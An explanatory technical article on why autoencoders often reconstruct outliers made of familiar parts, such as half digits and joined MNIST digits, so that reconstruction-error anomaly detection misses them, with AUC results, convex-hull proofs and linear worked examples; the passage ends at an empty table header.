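# Why autoencoders reconstruct unfamiliar images made of familiar parts, and why this defeats outlier detection by reconstruction error

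## How is reconstruction error used to find outliers?

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to output a copy of its input. An input from the distribution that produced the training data is an *inlier*, and any other input is an *outlier*, or out-of-distribution input. To detect outliers, engineers often train an autoencoder only on normal data, such as photographs of undamaged parts or readings from a healthy motor. They then measure how much each new input differs from its copy, which is the reconstruction error, and flag the inputs with high error. This works only if the autoencoder copies outliers badly, and often it doesn't. For example, it can accurately copy an unfamiliar image whose parts are all familiar, such as half a handwritten digit.

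Copying would be trivial if the network could pass its input straight through, so designers usually put a bottleneck in the middle. An *encoder* $E$ turns the input $x$ into a shorter list of numbers $z = E(x)$, called the *latent vector*. Its length is the *latent dimension*. A *decoder* $D$ then builds the copy $D(z)$ from the latent vector alone. *From Patterns to Threats* (2026) describes a detector for computer-controlled machinery that has a typical shape. Its encoder reduces 38 measurements to a latent vector of 6 numbers through layers of 24 and 12 units, and its decoder expands this vector back to 38 numbers through layers of 12 and 24 units.

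Training adjusts the weights of both halves to make the copies of $N$ training examples as close to the originals as possible, usually by minimising the mean squared difference:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_i - D(E(x_i))\|^2$$

The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the input and the copy. Some authors also divide by the number of pixels, which only changes the scale. Nobody has to label anything, because the input is also the correct output.

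*An Introduction to Autoencoders* (Michelucci, 2022) shows the effect of the bottleneck on MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. With a latent dimension of 8, the network reconstructed a 4 as a 9 and a 2 as something like a 3. With 16, the digits were mostly legible, and with 64 the copies were much better. But a network with enough capacity can learn the identity function, which copies every input perfectly, and then the quality of the copy gives no information about where the input came from.

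### The score and the threshold

After training, the same squared difference serves as an outlier score, the *reconstruction error*:

$$l(x) = \|x - D(E(x))\|^2$$

The detector flags $x$ when $l(x) > \tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold that the user picks.

Suppose each image has four pixels, and the normal images are plain grey patches with a brightness anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, give or take 0.05 of noise on each pixel. A good autoencoder with a latent dimension of 1 encodes each image as the average of its four pixels, then decodes it by setting all four pixels to that average.

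- The input (0.4, 0.4, 0.3, 0.3) has average 0.35. Every pixel of the copy is off by 0.05, so the error is 4 × 0.0025 = 0.01.
- The chequered input (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9) has average 0.5. Every pixel is off by 0.4, so the error is 4 × 0.16 = 0.64.

With $\tau$ = 0.05 the detector passes the grey patch and flags the chequered one, as it should.

Michelucci ran the same kind of test on real images. He trained an autoencoder with 64 latent numbers on the 60,000 MNIST training digits, then added one picture of a shoe to the 10,000 test digits. The shoe had the largest error, 0.062. The next largest was 0.022, for a scrawl that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9, so any threshold between those values would have flagged only the shoe. But the method doesn't specify a threshold. Michelucci's procedure is to sort the inputs by error and treat those with the largest errors as outliers, and he notes that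 deciding how many to take usually requires a lot of knowledge of the problem.

### Where the method came from and where it runs

Bourlard and Kamp (1988) studied networks of this kind for data compression in *Auto-association by multilayer perceptrons and singular value decomposition*. Japkowicz, Myers and Gluck (1995) moved from compression to classification in *A Novelty Detection Approach to Classification*. They trained a network to reconstruct positive examples of a class and expected it to reconstruct negative ones inaccurately. In *A Neural Network Autoassociator for Induction Motor Failure Prediction*, Petsche et al. (1995) reported small reconstruction errors on healthy motors and a larger one on a motor with a fault.

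The method is still widely used. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Are Unreliable*, list industrial inspection, medical imaging, video surveillance and structural monitoring among its applications. *Fault Detection and Explainable Classification in Automotive HIL Validation via Denoising Autoencoders* (2026) applies it to signals from car testing, where complete fault labels are hard to get, which makes a detector that needs only fault-free recordings attractive.

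Some of these detectors monitor other learned systems. In an early example, Pomerleau's *Input Reconstruction Reliability Estimation*, a neural network that steered a vehicle from camera images had a second set of outputs that reconstructed the image. Reconstruction error was one minus the correlation between the image and its reconstruction. On a quarter-mile stretch where a single-lane path turned into a two-lane street, this error had a correlation of 0.92 with the network's steering error. More recently, *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) included an autoencoder among eight methods meant to detect when an agent trained by trial and error is outside its training conditions.

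When an outlier scores below the threshold, the detector's output is the same as for a normal input, so nobody has a reason to check it. A false alarm at least leads somebody to look at the input, and they can find the mistake. Relying on a detector that misses outliers can be worse than having none. Pomerleau's vehicle drove faster when the reconstruction was better, so an unfamiliar road that happened to be reconstructed well would have raised its speed. Testing beforehand is of limited help because, as Bouman and Heskes point out, developers cannot accurately judge whether the network will fail on future data when the training data contain only normal examples.

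### What the training loss leaves out

This method assumes that an autoencoder reconstructs poorly what it was not trained on. *Supervised Versus Unsupervised Binary-Learning by Feedforward Neural Networks* states this as a strict rule that a new instance belongs to the class the network was trained on if and only if the network generalises to it. *Detecting the Unexpected* (2026), an applied paper on sensors in bridges, is just as categorical, stating that "anomalous samples result in high reconstruction error."

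Pomerleau gives a reasonable argument for the assumption. A network with few hidden units cannot represent every detail of an arbitrary image, so training uses the limited capacity for features that are common in the training set, and the network loses other features when it reconstructs an image. This seems to be right for inputs that look nothing like the training data. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, found that autoencoders trained on MNIST separate digits from pictures of clothing almost perfectly.

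But the argument is about capacity, and capacity only guarantees that the network copies *some* images badly. It does not settle which ones. The loss does not settle it either. Every term in $L$ is the error on a training example, and so is every term in the gradient that updates the weights. In the notation of Yoon and colleagues, with $p(x)$ for the density of the training data, the loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(x)}[\,l(x)\,]$$

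and an input with $p(x) = 0$ contributes nothing to that average, whatever its error. As they put it, the objective "does not penalize the reconstruction of outliers."

The toy detector has this gap. A plain patch with brightness 0.9 is far brighter than any patch in training, but its average is 0.9, so the copy is perfect, the error is 0, and the detector passes it. If the decoder instead painted the patch black whenever the latent number exceeded 0.6, the error would be 4 × 0.81 = 3.24, and the detector would flag the patch. The training loss would be the same, because no training image has a latent number that high. Since training uses no other measure, which of the two autoencoders it produces depends on the architecture and the optimiser. Averaging and repainting is much more natural for a smooth function than switching to black at 0.6.

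A probability model's density must integrate to one, so putting more probability on the training data leaves less for other inputs. Reconstruction error has no such constraint, so it can be low for all inputs at once.

### What counts as an outlier

Judging whether a detector has missed an outlier requires a definition of outliers that does not depend on the detector. Yoon and colleagues first define $x$ as an outlier if $p(x) \le \rho$ for some cutoff $\rho$, and then set $\rho = 0$. An outlier is then an input outside the *support* of the data distribution, the region where $p(x) > 0$. *Outlier reconstruction* occurs when such an input, like the bright patch, nevertheless has $l(x) < \tau$.

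The definition uses a density of zero because with a positive cutoff, whether an image counts as an outlier would depend on how the data is recorded. For example, re-recording pixel brightness on a logarithmic scale stretches some regions of the space of images and squeezes others. This changes the density at each point, so an image could cross the cutoff even though the picture is the same. A density of zero stays zero under any such reversible change. The definition also fits most of the cases that researchers argue about. Yoon and colleagues mention SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of animals and vehicles), which a classifier can tell apart perfectly.

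If outliers are defined as inputs outside the support of $p(x)$, strange but possible inputs don't count as outliers. A very badly drawn 4 is an inlier if people occasionally draw 4s that way. Nobody can compute $p(x)$ for handwriting, so experimenters need test images that they know are outside the support because of how they chose or built them.

### The hold-out-digit test

MNIST is an easy source of such images. The experimenter removes one digit, say every 9, from the training set, trains the autoencoder on the other nine digits, and then tests whether reconstruction error separates the missing digit from the rest on new images. Repeating this for each digit gives ten results. Yoon and colleagues keep the standard 10,000 test images and split the others into 54,000 for training and 6,000 for validation before removing the held-out digit. Bouman and Heskes explain that researchers reuse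 classification datasets this way because datasets with true anomalies are rare. They also warn that researchers haven't agreed on which digits, or how many, should count as normal, so results from different papers often can't be compared.

Detectors are usually evaluated by their *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of outliers caught against the share of inliers falsely flagged as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that a random outlier scores higher than a random inlier. For example, if two outliers have errors of 0.30 and 0.04 and three inliers have errors of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, the outlier scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC below 0.5 means that outliers tend to look more normal than inliers.

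AUC does not depend on how common outliers are, which makes comparisons easier but can mislead in practice. Some papers therefore report *AUPR* (also written AUPRC), the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall is the share of outliers that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged inputs that are outliers. Suppose a detector flags 90% of outliers and 5% of inliers. On a test set with 1,000 of each, it flags 950 inputs, of which 900 are outliers, so its precision is about 95%. Michelucci gives roughly 0.1% as the usual share of fraud in credit card data. Among a million transactions at that rate, the same detector flags 50,850, of which 900 are fraud, so its precision falls to under 2% while its AUC stays the same. A detector that scores at random has an AUPR equal to the share of outliers, so an AUPR of 0.5 is chance on a balanced test but would be excellent for fraud.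 Mittag and colleagues report both measures, while Yoon and colleagues report AUC.

For a plain autoencoder on the ten hold-out tests, Yoon and colleagues obtained these AUCs:

| Held-out digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.819 | 0.131 | 0.843 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.537 |

The average is 0.677, which is poor for a task that people would find easy. The held-out classes can be distinguished from the others, since a modified autoencoder from the same paper, with a training term that works against copying outliers, averages 0.955. The plain autoencoder is barely better than chance for 7 and 9. It is far worse than chance for 1, because a random 1 gets a lower error than a random inlier about 87% of the time, even though the network was never trained on 1s.

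Yoon and colleagues suggest that the other nine digits may contain enough visual features to rebuild the missing one. For instance, a 4 laid over a 7 gives a shape close to a 9. This explanation is plausible for the 9, but I consider the 1 weak evidence for it.

An image of a 1 is mostly black pixels with a single stroke, so there is little for any autoencoder to get wrong. The hold-out test can't show whether a 1 is reconstructed well because it is simple or because the autoencoder recombines familiar parts.

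## What does an autoencoder do with half a digit or two joined digits?

In the hold-out test, the experimenter can't control what the outlier has in common with the training data. Yoon and colleagues therefore made outliers by cutting up real MNIST test digits. Every stroke comes from a class of digit the autoencoder trained on, but the whole image could not occur in MNIST. Reconstruction error barely separated half digits from whole ones, and it separated joined digits only moderately well.

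### Building the two test sets

*HalfMNIST* consists of MNIST test images with either the upper or the lower half blacked out at random. *ChimeraMNIST* joins the upper part of one test image to the lower part of another from a different class, with a blank band six pixels high in between. For example, a chimera might have the top of a 3 and the bottom of a 7. Each set has 10,000 images of 28 by 28 pixels, used only for testing.

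The paper does not specify which rows of the two digits are kept in a chimera. Two full halves plus the band would take up 34 rows, so six must be removed. If they come from the middle, the band replaces the centre of the digit. If they come from the outer edges, each part moves outwards by three rows and loses almost no ink, because MNIST digits have a black margin. According to Idiap's *The MNIST Database of Handwritten Digits*, the makers scaled each digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box and centred it in the frame. Either way, the chimera has two familiar parts and a gap that normal digits don't have.

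The centring also helps to make the half digits outliers. The lower half of a 7 is a short stroke that could pass for a 1, but if someone had written only that stroke, the makers of MNIST would have enlarged and centred it. In HalfMNIST it stays small and off-centre. The gap in the chimeras has a similar effect. If the loop of a 9 touched the stem of a 7 below it, the two would make a decent 9, which would not be an outlier. The gap prevents this, though the authors don't give that as their reason for adding it.

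### What the autoencoder copies

This time the authors trained the autoencoder on all ten digits. Its encoder has five convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by a layer that produces the latent vector. The decoder builds the whole copy from that one vector, with no separate channels for the top and bottom of the image. The authors tried latent dimensions from 2 to 256 and chose the one that performed best on a separate set of outliers. They don't report which one they used for this test, but the MNIST model released in the accompanying code repository, *normalized autoencoders* (Yoon, Noh and Park, 2021), has the label "z32", which suggests 32 latent numbers. That model is the modified autoencoder, whereas the paper's example images come from a plain autoencoder with the same architecture.

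If a decoder trained only on whole digits turned half a 3 into a whole 3, the reconstruction error would make the half digit easy to detect. For example, if the missing half had 60 white pixels, each with a value of 1, drawing them would add 60 to the squared error, or 60/784 ≈ 0.077 per pixel. That is more than the error of the shoe in Michelucci's experiment.

The autoencoder copies half a digit as half a digit, with the other half left black, and it copies a chimera of two joined digits as a chimera. In the paper's examples, it also copies a completely black image and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, but it fails to copy a shirt.

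The AUCs, with normal MNIST test digits as the inliers, are:

| Outliers | AUC of the plain autoencoder |
|---|---|
| Half digits (HalfMNIST) | 0.523 |
| Joined digits (ChimeraMNIST) | 0.761 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.885 |
| Plain grey images | 0.934 |
| Clothing (FashionMNIST) | very close to 1.0 |
| Random noise | 1.00 |

A random half digit has a larger reconstruction error than a random whole digit in only about 52 of 100 comparisons. For chimeras, which join two digits, the figure is about 76 of 100, so the error is still useful for detecting them.

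Suppose that the logarithms of the errors follow bell curves of equal width for inliers and outliers, and that the user sets the threshold so that 5% of normal digits trigger a false alarm. An AUC of 0.523 then corresponds to catching about 6% of half digits, hardly more than the 5% that random flagging would catch. An AUC of 0.761 corresponds to catching about 26% of chimeras, and 0.885 to about 52% of Omniglot characters. These percentages are only a rough guide, since the real error distributions surely differ from this assumption. Still, a detector that misses most chimeras would be of little use for inspection, even though its AUC is well above chance.

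Each grey image has a single brightness, which the authors drew from the range between black and white. The one they show is black, and the autoencoder copies it. The AUC of 0.934 for grey images is consistent with a network that copies only the darkest ones well, but the authors don't break the result down by brightness.

The results for clothing and noise show that the autoencoder has not simply learned to copy everything. If it had, every image would have an error near zero, and a shirt would be no easier to detect than half a 3. According to Yoon and colleagues, early work on regularised autoencoders (those trained with an added restriction) mostly tried to prevent this kind of copying. Their experiment shows that preventing it isn't enough, because this autoencoder is far from copying everything and reconstruction error still misses nearly all the half digits.

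### What strict part-by-part copying would predict

The authors suggest that the network deals with the parts of an image separately. If this were literally true, it would have consequences that the AUCs can check. Write an image as an upper half $u$ and a lower half $v$. If the copy of each half depended only on that half, the error would be a sum of two independent pieces:

$$l(u, v) = l_{\text{top}}(u) + l_{\text{bottom}}(v)$$

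Suppose a 3 has an error of 2 in its upper half and 4 in its lower half, and an 8 has errors of 5 and 3. The whole digits then score 6 and 8. Ignoring the blank band, the two possible chimeras score 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 4 = 9. Both pairs average 7, and a chimera scores higher than a whole digit in two of the four comparisons, so the AUC is 0.5. More generally, swapping halves would only recombine the same errors, and the AUC for chimeras would be close to 0.5.

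If separation is strict, the AUC should be lower for half digits. A blank half should add almost no reconstruction error, so the four half digits in this example score 2, 4, 5 and 3, all below both whole digits, and the AUC is 0. Errors vary more with real digits, so the AUC wouldn't be as low as 0, but it should be well below 0.5.

The measured values, 0.761 for chimeras and 0.523 for half digits, are both higher than these predictions, so the network did not treat the halves as fully independent. Something about the unfamiliar whole raised the error, though by too little to make detection reliable. The blank band may account for some of the increase for chimeras, because a single digit with a band through it would also be unfamiliar. The experiment did not include such an image, so it can't separate the effect of the band from the effect of mismatched halves.

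The modified autoencoder has the same layers and reaches an AUC of 0.999 on half digits and 0.992 on chimeras, so the architecture doesn't explain the weak detection either.

### The held-out digits again

Yoon and colleagues also tentatively attribute the hold-out results to recombination, and they consider the problem worst for the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. For each of these digits, they trained a separate autoencoder without it, and in their examples each autoencoder copies its missing digit well.

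The 7 and the 9 clearly belong in this group, since their AUCs are close to chance. The 4 is less clear, because its AUC of 0.661 is not far below the 0.734 for the 3, which the authors don't include. They give standard errors over ten training runs only for their modified autoencoder, so it's hard to know whether a gap of this size would remain after retraining.

The proposed recombination of a 4 and a 7 into a 9 also differs from a chimera, whose two parts lie in separate regions of the image. To produce the 9, the network would have to lay one shape over the other and merge the strokes where they overlap. A network could be good at one task and bad at the other, so the 9 and the chimeras test different abilities.

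Changing the length of training did little to help the autoencoder trained without 9s detect them. The authors varied it while studying their modified method. The AUC for detecting 9s was 0.486 before any training, 0.581 after 10 epochs (passes through the training data), and between 0.532 and 0.548 at 50, 100, 150 and 200 epochs. Training is supposed to lower the error on the nine normal digits and leave it high on the missing one, which would push the AUC towards 1. Since the AUC hardly moved, the errors on 9s must have fallen roughly in step with the errors on the normal digits.

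The same group repeated part of the hold-out test two years later. Yoon, Noh and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Models for Anomaly Detection*, report the AUPR of a plain autoencoder for five missing digits:

| Held-out digit | 1 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC (2021) | 0.131 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.542 | 0.537 |
| AUPR (2023) | 0.062 | 0.204 | 0.259 | 0.125 | 0.113 |

Chance AUPR is only about 0.1 here if the test set keeps MNIST's usual proportions, so these AUPRs are better than they look next to the AUCs. The 7 and the 9 are again close to chance, the 1 is below it, and the 4 and the 5 are above it. Both measures put the five digits in the same order. This agreement makes a fluke in the original training runs less likely, although a rerun by an independent group would be stronger evidence.

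### How the authors interpret the results

Yoon and colleagues call data *compositional* if each example can be broken down into smaller, reusable components. MNIST is compositional because its digits are made of straight lines and curves that recur from one digit to the next. The researchers hypothesize that an autoencoder can reconstruct an outlier made of components that occur in the training data. They built the two test sets to demonstrate this, and they note that the images are outside the convex hull of the MNIST digits, meaning that no weighted average of normal digits would produce them. This matters because a competing explanation is that autoencoders reconstruct outliers well when the outliers lie between training images.

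It seems, they write, that an autoencoder learns to copy each part "separately" and cannot tell "whether the combination of the parts is valid as a whole." They suspect this happens because many numbers in the latent vector jointly encode each image.

This caution is appropriate because the experiments measure how well reconstruction error separates certain images from normal digits, not what the encoder or decoder computes for each part. A half digit is also easier to copy than a whole one simply because it has less ink. The comparison with strict part-by-part copying also suggests that "separately" is too strong if taken literally. The results better support the weaker claim that an invalid combination adds some error, but often less than the normal variation in error from one digit to another.

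Jeon and Yoon make a bolder claim in *Outlier Reconstruction*, the page for their interactive demonstration. They write that the paper "reveals that the assumption is false", meaning the assumption that outliers have large reconstruction errors. A few well-copied half digits are enough to show that it is false as a universal rule. But the same autoencoder detects clothing and noise almost perfectly, so the assumption does hold for some outliers.

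### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of HalfMNIST or ChimeraMNIST, so the values 0.523 and 0.761 rest on one group's work. The closest recent experiment is by Bouman and Heskes, who trained convolutional autoencoders with a latent dimension of 2 on small subsets of MNIST, one containing only the digits 4, 5 and 7 and another only 0 and 1. Because the latent space had only two dimensions, they could map the reconstruction error across all of it. The error mostly grew with distance from the normal data. But they also found areas of low error that contained few normal images, including one at the edge of the region for the 1s, and they used such areas to construct anomalies that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

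This confirms that a trained network can copy images unlike its training data. It is weaker evidence about the role of familiar parts, because Bouman and Heskes searched for inputs on which their networks already had a low error. Yoon and colleagues decided how to cut and join digits without using the network, so their method did not guarantee a good copy.

Researchers still treat the general problem as unsolved. In *MSS-PAE*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2025) call it "unexpected reconstruction" and attribute it partly to overconfidence, meaning that the autoencoder copies inputs well in regions where outliers may lie. That description would cover half digits, but it doesn't explain why half a 3 would fall in such a region and a shirt would not.

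## How can an image outside the convex hull be reconstructed exactly?

A linear autoencoder that copies a set of images perfectly also copies every sum and difference of them. Some of these are outliers that no averaging of training images could produce, so an image can lie outside the convex hull of the training data and still have a reconstruction error of zero. Real autoencoders aren't linear, but the linear case is simple enough to work out completely, and the result depends on which parts occur together in the training set.

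### Averages and weighted sums

An image with $n$ pixels is a point in $n$-dimensional space, with one coordinate per pixel. The *convex hull* of the training images is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Their *span* is the set of all their weighted sums, with weights of any sign and size. The span contains the hull and is usually much larger.

Suppose images have only two pixels, and the training set consists of $a = (0.6, 0.2)$ and $b = (0.4, 0.4)$.

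- The image (0.5, 0.3) is half of $a$ plus half of $b$. It is in the hull, which is the line segment between $a$ and $b$.
- The image (0.2, 0.6) is $2b - a$. It is on the same line but beyond $b$, so it is in the span and outside the hull.
- The image (1, 1) is $2.5b$. It isn't on the line at all, but it is in the span, which here is the whole plane.

In a linear autoencoder, the encoder and the decoder each multiply their input by a matrix and add nothing, so together they amount to a single matrix $P$. If the autoencoder copies $a$ and $b$ exactly, then

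$$P(2b - a) = 2Pb - Pa = 2b - a$$

and it copies the outlier (0.2, 0.6) exactly too. The same goes for any other weighted sum of images that it copies. Yoon and colleagues make a similar point about principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most and is the linear counterpart of an autoencoder. It would reconstruct any outlier that lies on its principal axis.

With two pixels, an autoencoder that copies the whole span of the training images copies every image. In larger images, that span can be a small part of the space, so a linear autoencoder can reconstruct most images poorly and still copy some outliers perfectly.

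### Why half digits and chimeras are outside the hull

Yoon and colleagues don't prove that their half digits and chimeras are outside the convex hull, but a proof takes only a few lines because pixel values are never negative.

Take a half digit whose lower half is black, and suppose it were a weighted average of training images $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with weights $w_1, \dots, w_N$. At any pixel $p$ in the lower half, the average would have to be black:

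$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, x_i(p) = 0$$

No term in this sum is negative, so each must be zero. Every training image with a positive weight is therefore black at $p$. The same holds for every pixel in the lower half, so the average can only use training images whose lower half is completely black. If the training set has no such image, the half digit is outside the hull. Likewise, a half digit with a black upper half is outside the hull if no training image has a completely black upper half. A training set of whole digits centred in the frame should meet both conditions, since each digit has ink above and below the middle.

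The proof requires pixels that are exactly black, and Yoon and colleagues' pixels may not be, because they add a little random noise to the pixel values before scaling them to between 0 and 1. With the usual 256 grey levels, a black pixel then has a value of up to 1/256. The proof can be adapted by using total brightness. The black half has 14 × 28 = 392 pixels, so its total brightness is at most 392/256, or about 1.5. Suppose every training digit has a total above this limit in that half, which takes only two white pixels. The total brightness of a weighted average is the weighted average of the totals, so every weighted average of the training digits is also above the limit and can't equal the half digit.

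For a chimera, the same argument applies to the blank band. The band has 6 × 28 = 168 pixels, and a weighted average can be black in all of them only if every image given positive weight is black there too. The chimera is therefore outside the convex hull if no training digit is blank across all six rows. A digit could be blank there only if it were in two widely separated pieces or missed the middle of the frame altogether. With noise, the band's total brightness is at most 168/256, or about 0.66, so it is enough for every training digit to have one white pixel in the band.

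This proof doesn't depend on the two parts coming from different digits. A single 3 with a band through it would be outside the hull for the same reason. Without the band, the proof would need a stronger condition. A weighted average has ink wherever any of its images has ink, so an average could equal the chimera only if every image in it fit inside the chimera's strokes. Few whole digits would fit, but a thin 1 might fit inside a thick stroke, so the proof would require checking each training image.

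### Ordinary test images are outside too

Most normal images are outside the convex hull of the training images, so being outside it is not a useful sign of an outlier. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, looked for the weighted average of training images closest to each test image in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Every test image in both datasets was outside the hull. For CIFAR-10, the distance to the hull ranged from 1% to 27% of the hull's diameter and averaged 10%.

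*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains that the volume of high-dimensional shapes concentrates near their boundary. In a ball with 784 dimensions, for example, the outermost 1% of the radius contains 99.96% of the volume. A new point in the ball is therefore almost certainly near the surface, where there are too few training points for their convex hull to enclose it.

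*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) quotes a theorem on when a new point falls inside the convex hull of the training points. If points are spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, then as $d$ grows, a new point is almost certain to be inside the hull of $N$ others if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost certain to be outside if $N$ is below it. For $d = 784$, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the threshold is about $10^{115}$ images, while MNIST has 60,000 for training. Digits don't fill a ball evenly, so this is only a rough indication of how far short MNIST falls.

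They also measured how many test images are inside the hull after reducing each image to a few numbers. One method was a random linear projection, and the other was to randomly choose some of the 512 outputs of a late layer of ResNet18, an image-recognition network pretrained on a large photograph collection.

| Dataset and method | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, random projection | 83% | 12% | 0% |
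| MNIST, trained ResNet18 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR-10, random projection | 89% | 41% | 15% |
| CIFAR-10, trained ResNet18 | 92% | 21% | 0% |

Even though images vary in only a few ways, such as slant and stroke width, a new image can still be outside the convex hull of the training images. Balestriero and colleagues drew artificial data from a one-dimensional curve that bends through many dimensions, and found that the number of points needed to enclose a new one still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions the curve passed through. Two pixels are enough to see why. The images (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) are on a quarter circle. The second is between the other two along the curve, but it is not on the straight line between them, so it is outside their hull.

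Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the hull should be measured along the curve. He trained classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, then used an autoencoder to compress the 128 outputs of their last hidden layer to four or eight numbers, which were enough to preserve the classifiers' accuracy. Most test images were inside the hull of the training images when both were represented by those numbers. He also found that closeness to training images predicted accuracy better than being in the hull did.

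Compression can also move points inside the convex hull, though. Balestriero and colleagues took the 256 corners of an eight-dimensional cube, none of which is an average of the others, and drew them in two dimensions with eight popular methods. The drawings lost most of the structure that made every corner an extreme point. Bonnasse-Gahot's reduction is better justified than those drawings, because the classifier still works after it. But the information a classifier needs to name a digit may not be enough for a detector to reject half a digit, and he tested ordinary images, not outliers.

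Both sides agree that new handwritten digits lie outside the convex hull in pixel space, which is where reconstruction error is measured. An autoencoder that copies new digits well is therefore already copying images outside the hull. The proofs that half digits and chimeras lie outside the hull rule out averaging as the explanation for their good copies, but they don't show that these images are unusual, since ordinary new digits lie outside it too.

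An image's distance from the hull might be more informative than whether it lies inside. When Yousefzadeh shuffled the pixels of the CIFAR-10 images, the test images ended up orders of magnitude further from the hull. Yoon and colleagues don't report whether half digits are further from the hull than whole test digits, so there is no evidence yet that distance would separate the two.

### Ten tops and ten bottoms

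Suppose every image consists of one of ten tops and one of ten bottoms, numbered 0 to 9 after the digits they come from. We write $[t|b]$ for the image with top $t$ and bottom $b$, and encode it as 20 numbers. The first ten are a *one-hot* code for the top, with a 1 in the position given by the top's number and 0 everywhere else. The last ten encode the bottom in the same way. There are 100 possible images, and the code for each has exactly two 1s.

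Suppose the training set contains only 19 of the images. Ten are the matching pairs $[0|0], [1|1], \dots, [9|9]$, and the other nine are $[0|1], [1|2], \dots, [8|9]$. Top 0 with bottom 2 is not among them, but three images that are can build it:

$$[0|2] = [0|1] - [1|1] + [1|2]$$

With only the first three tops and bottoms written out, the numbers are

$$(1,0,0\,|\,0,0,1) = (1,0,0\,|\,0,1,0) - (0,1,0\,|\,0,1,0) + (0,1,0\,|\,0,0,1)$$

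Subtracting $[1|1]$ removes the two unwanted parts, bottom 1 and top 1. A linear autoencoder that copies the three training images exactly must therefore also copy $[0|2]$ exactly.

Other unseen images may need a longer sum. For top 2 with bottom 0 it is

$$[2|0] = [2|2] - [1|2] + [1|1] - [0|1] + [0|0]$$

We can find such a sum by drawing a dot for each of the 20 parts and a line between two parts whenever a training image contains both. We then follow the lines from the top of the unseen image to its bottom, adding the image for the first line, subtracting the second, adding the third and so on. The parts in between cancel, leaving only the unseen image's top and bottom. The number of lines followed is always odd, because each line joins a top and a bottom, so the last image is added. This works for every unseen image if the lines connect all the parts into a single network, which takes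 at least 19 lines.

The 19 training images span a 19-dimensional space. In the order $[0|0], [0|1], [1|1], [1|2]$ and so on, each image contains a part missing from all the earlier ones, so none is a weighted sum of those before it. More training images wouldn't add a twentieth dimension, because in every image the numbers for the tops and the numbers for the bottoms have the same total, and weighted sums preserve this equality.

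An autoencoder with a latent dimension of 19 can therefore copy the training images perfectly, and if it is linear, it also copies the 81 unseen images perfectly. None of those 81 is in the convex hull of the training images. For example, a weighted average equal to $[0|2]$ could include only images that have a 0 everywhere $[0|2]$ does, and the only such image is $[0|2]$ itself, which is not in the training set. The closest weighted average of training images is at a squared distance of 0.75 from $[0|2]$, but the linear autoencoder reconstructs $[0|2]$ with an error of 0.

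The autoencoder also exactly copies a black image and overlays such as tops 4 and 7 together with bottoms 4 and 7. When it copies two images exactly, it also copies their sum, so it reproduces an image a thousand times too bright just as accurately. This is a simple example of the accurate reconstruction arbitrarily far from the data that Bouman and Heskes describe. However, the autoencoder cannot exactly reproduce a top without a bottom.

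The cancellation would also work with actual pictures in place of the one-hot code if every image reused exactly the same ten upper halves and ten lower halves. Handwriting isn't that regular, so for real digits the sums would hold only approximately.

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, use the same alternating sum for classifiers that must recognise combinations missing from their training data. In their running example, the training photographs show waterbirds on water, landbirds on land and landbirds on water, but no waterbirds on land. The code for the missing combination is the sum of the first two codes minus the third. They prove that with two attributes of $d$ values each, $2d - 1$ well-chosen combinations are enough to build all $d^2$. For the ten tops and ten bottoms here, that is 19 combinations. If the combinations are random, the number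 needed grows roughly as $d \log d$, and about 50 draws would connect all the tops and bottoms roughly nine times out of ten.

### When only matching halves occur

If the training set contains only the ten matching pairs, each top has a line only to its own bottom, so no walk leads from top 0 to bottom 2. The span has ten dimensions and contains none of the 90 mismatched images.

Suppose the autoencoder has a latent dimension of 10 and outputs the point in the span that is closest to the input. For $[0|2]$, this is halfway between two normal images:

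$$\tfrac{1}{2}[0|0] + \tfrac{1}{2}[2|2]$$

The copy has top 0, top 2, bottom 0 and bottom 2, all at half strength. It differs from the input by 0.5 in four places, so the squared error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. Normal images have an error of 0, so the detector separates them perfectly from mismatched ones.

Between these extremes, the tops and bottoms may form several separate groups. For example, the digits 0 to 4 could exchange halves among themselves, and so could the digits 5 to 9, with no exchange between the two groups. Within each group, the autoencoder copies all combinations exactly. For a combination across groups, the squared error is

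$$\frac{1}{m_1} + \frac{1}{m_2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the numbers of parts in the two groups. In every weighted sum of training images, the tops and bottoms of each group have equal totals. A combination across groups breaks this equality by 1 in each group. The closest image in the span restores it by spreading the correction evenly over the group's $m$ parts, which costs $m \times (1/m)^2 = 1/m$ in squared error. A top without a bottom breaks the equality in one group only, so its error is $1/m$.

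| Training images | Dimension of the span | Unseen images copied exactly | Error of the other unseen images | Error of a top without a bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
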